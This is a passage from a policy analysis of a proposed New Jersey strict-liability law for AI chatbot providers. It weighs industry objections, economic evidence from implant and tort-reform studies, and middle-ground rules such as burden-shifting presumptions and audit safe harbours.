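The last major objection is that large and uncertain liability would make chatbots less useful. In New Jersey, Kanitra compared critics of AI to cavemen trying to stamp out a fire they had not discovered. Murphy did not specify her reservations in Pizarro's report, which also gives no reason for McClellan's vote against the bill. Opponents in other states have been more specific:

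1. A provider that pays for every injury still receives only part of the benefit from its chatbot's good answers.

2. Answers about health and distress are among the most useful, but they are also among the most likely to lead to a claim.

3. Refusing to answer is often the cheapest way to avoid liability, and small providers may have to close.

4. So strict liability would deprive people of help that is worth more than the harm it prevents.

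NetChoice predicts in *Testimony in Opposition to Minnesota SF 4997 and Proposed Amendments* (2026) that companies would "over-censor or withdraw beneficial tools". The Maryland Chamber of Commerce expects the state's residents to have fewer useful AI tools. In *Opposition to Maryland HB 1250*, Lestock (2026) objects on behalf of wireless companies that use chatbots for customer service.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines each year. The answers are worth $10 million to users, but two of them cause injuries of $2 million each, so users gain $6 million overall. Suppose also that the answers bring the provider only $1 million in extra subscriptions. Under the broad reading, the provider would owe $4 million for the injuries and lose $3 million overall, so it will refuse to answer these questions. Under the narrow reading, it would owe the $4 million only if the chatbot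 was defective.

If a $500,000 drug database would prevent both injuries in the example, the provider would buy it, keep answering and still make $500,000. Providers are therefore most likely to stop giving useful answers when no cheap safeguard exists, and in those cases the narrow reading would often protect them from liability.

Strict liability is harder to apply well to small providers. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the internet policy consumer group Public Knowledge, notes that a lawsuit that would be a nuisance to OpenAI could shut down a small open-source team. That team may have little control over what others do with its model. But a company with $50,000 can lose at most $50,000, however large the award. Liability may therefore do too little to make the smallest providers careful, and the people they injure may go uncompensated. Compulsory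 insurance would help with both problems, but it would raise the cost of starting a company.

Large companies might worry that jurors will make them pay just because they are rich. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors and AI, cites earlier research by Hans that found no support for the simple version of this belief.

### How the objections apply to each reading

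| Objection | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every answer | Weak, because the provider can defend itself by proving that a danger was unknowable | Strong, though proximate cause excludes some injuries |
| Careful companies would have to pay | Only if the chatbot was still defective | Strong |
| Providers would withdraw useful answers | Moderate | Strong where no cheap safeguard exists |
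| Small providers could not afford the claims | Applies | Applies to more claims |
| Businesses would pay for faults in models they did not build | Moderate, because some sellers could leave the case | Strong |

The objections about unforeseeable answers and careful companies depend mostly on the broad reading of the bill. A legislator persuaded only by those two objections could largely meet them by amending Section 4 to require a defect.

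### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied how product liability affects innovation and safety, though not for chatbots. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products. For the average firm in the sample, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. At very high levels, the effect was negative. This suggests that the size of expected liability costs matters more than whether liability exists, but a comparison between industries cannot fully separate the effect of liability from that of other differences between them.

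*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies what happened after jaw implants from a small company called Vitek failed in many patients around 1990. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont generally won, but spent millions of dollars on lawyers. It and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

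Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials. Implant patents fell by about 36 percent relative to the others. Patents for the suppliers' own materials did not fall significantly, so the lawsuits mostly hurt companies further down the supply chain. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected the suppliers from many such suits.

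The closest parallel to DuPont is a company that publishes a free model and earns nothing when someone builds a therapy app on it. If users of the app could sue that company, it might forbid such uses or stop publishing models. OpenAI differs because chatbots are its main business, whereas implants were a tiny part of DuPont's. Patents measure how much companies invent, not how safe their products are. The implant suits arose under ordinary product liability law, which requires a defect, so the study's warning applies to the narrow reading as well as the broad one.

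Liability can also encourage inventors. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. A likely reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less need for safer equipment. By the same logic, a bank that is liable for its chatbot might pay more for a safer model.

Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of light aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine, and found no good evidence that product liability had made them safer. They argue that regulators and the fear of losing customers already push companies to make popular products safe. Chatbots have fewer regulators than aircraft or vaccines, and users know little about how often chatbots injure people, so liability might do more good here.

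Rubin and Shepherd, in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), estimated that American states' limits on lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. One explanation is that medicines and safety equipment became cheaper. But those reforms mostly changed damages and other rules, and the states that adopted them may have differed in ways the study could not measure.

### Rules between negligence and the broad reading

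A court could presume that a chatbot was defective once a user showed that its design had caused her injury, and let the provider prove otherwise. California has had a similar rule since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The European directive also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

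Public Knowledge describes the AI LEAD Act as requiring developers to prove that they used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed, but Barnes & Thornburg reads the bill as leaving the plaintiff to prove that a feasible alternative existed. Congress would need to clarify who has the burden of proof, because that side loses when the evidence is poor.

A presumption looks like the best compromise for New Jersey. It would address the problem of hidden evidence without making the provider pay for the burn from the bread recipe. It would also give providers a reason to preserve old models, since a provider that could no longer test its chatbot would have trouble proving it was safe.

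A safe harbour could give a provider that passed an independent audit either a full defence or a presumption in its favour. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defence to injury claims if a private body had certified their models. The New Jersey Products Liability Act already has a milder rule for medicines. Courts presume that a warning is adequate if the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved it, but the injured person can rebut that presumption.

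Chatbots have no regulator like the FDA, and audit standards could quickly go out of date. Barnes, an AI consultant interviewed by Giella, warned that "the capability moves every quarter". A full defence for passing an audit would also remove the financial reason to do more than the audit required. Weil makes the same complaint about negligence. A presumption would preserve some of that incentive.

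A bill in the New York State Senate would instead excuse a company that corrected the chatbot's information and cured the harm within 30 days of notice. A company could meet those conditions if its chatbot misquoted an airfare, but not if the harm was a death.

**Strict liability for developers only.** The company that trains a model is usually best able to make it safer. Businesses that merely offer a chatbot could remain liable for their own carelessness. If the bank's customer sued over Penny's false foreclosure notice, she could probably prove that the bank was careless to connect Penny to another customer's file. The rule would be hardest on developers of free models, so legislators might exempt those that do not offer a chatbot themselves.

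*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains that Colorado's 2026 AI law instead divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. Juries' fault percentages can be unreliable, however. The same study cites research by Best and Donohue, who compared states where victims recover nothing if they are mostly at fault with states that only reduce their damages. Juries in the stricter states were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault. New Jersey is one of the stricter states, so its jurors might also adjust the percentages to get the result they want.

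Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), proposes judging some computers by what they do instead of how their makers designed them. A court could ask whether a person who gave the chatbot's answer would have been negligent. A pharmacist who told a patient to take methotrexate every day would be negligent, so the chatbot's provider would be liable without any argument about alternative designs. The provider would not be liable for an accurate description of a poor prognosis, because a doctor who gave one would not be negligent. The test is harder to apply to a companion chatbot, because a court would have to decide whether to compare it to a therapist or to a friend, who owes fewer duties.

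New Jersey could limit strict liability to the worst injuries by removing the defect requirement for "covered harms" and keeping it for all other injuries. The June 2026 revision of the template by Winters and colleagues defines "covered harm" as death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that requires urgent treatment. The revision uses the term for risk assessments, and its liability rule still covers "any injury". The student who hurt himself would probably benefit from the change if a court treated his injury as a suicide attempt. The arthritis patient, who survived, would still have to prove a defect.
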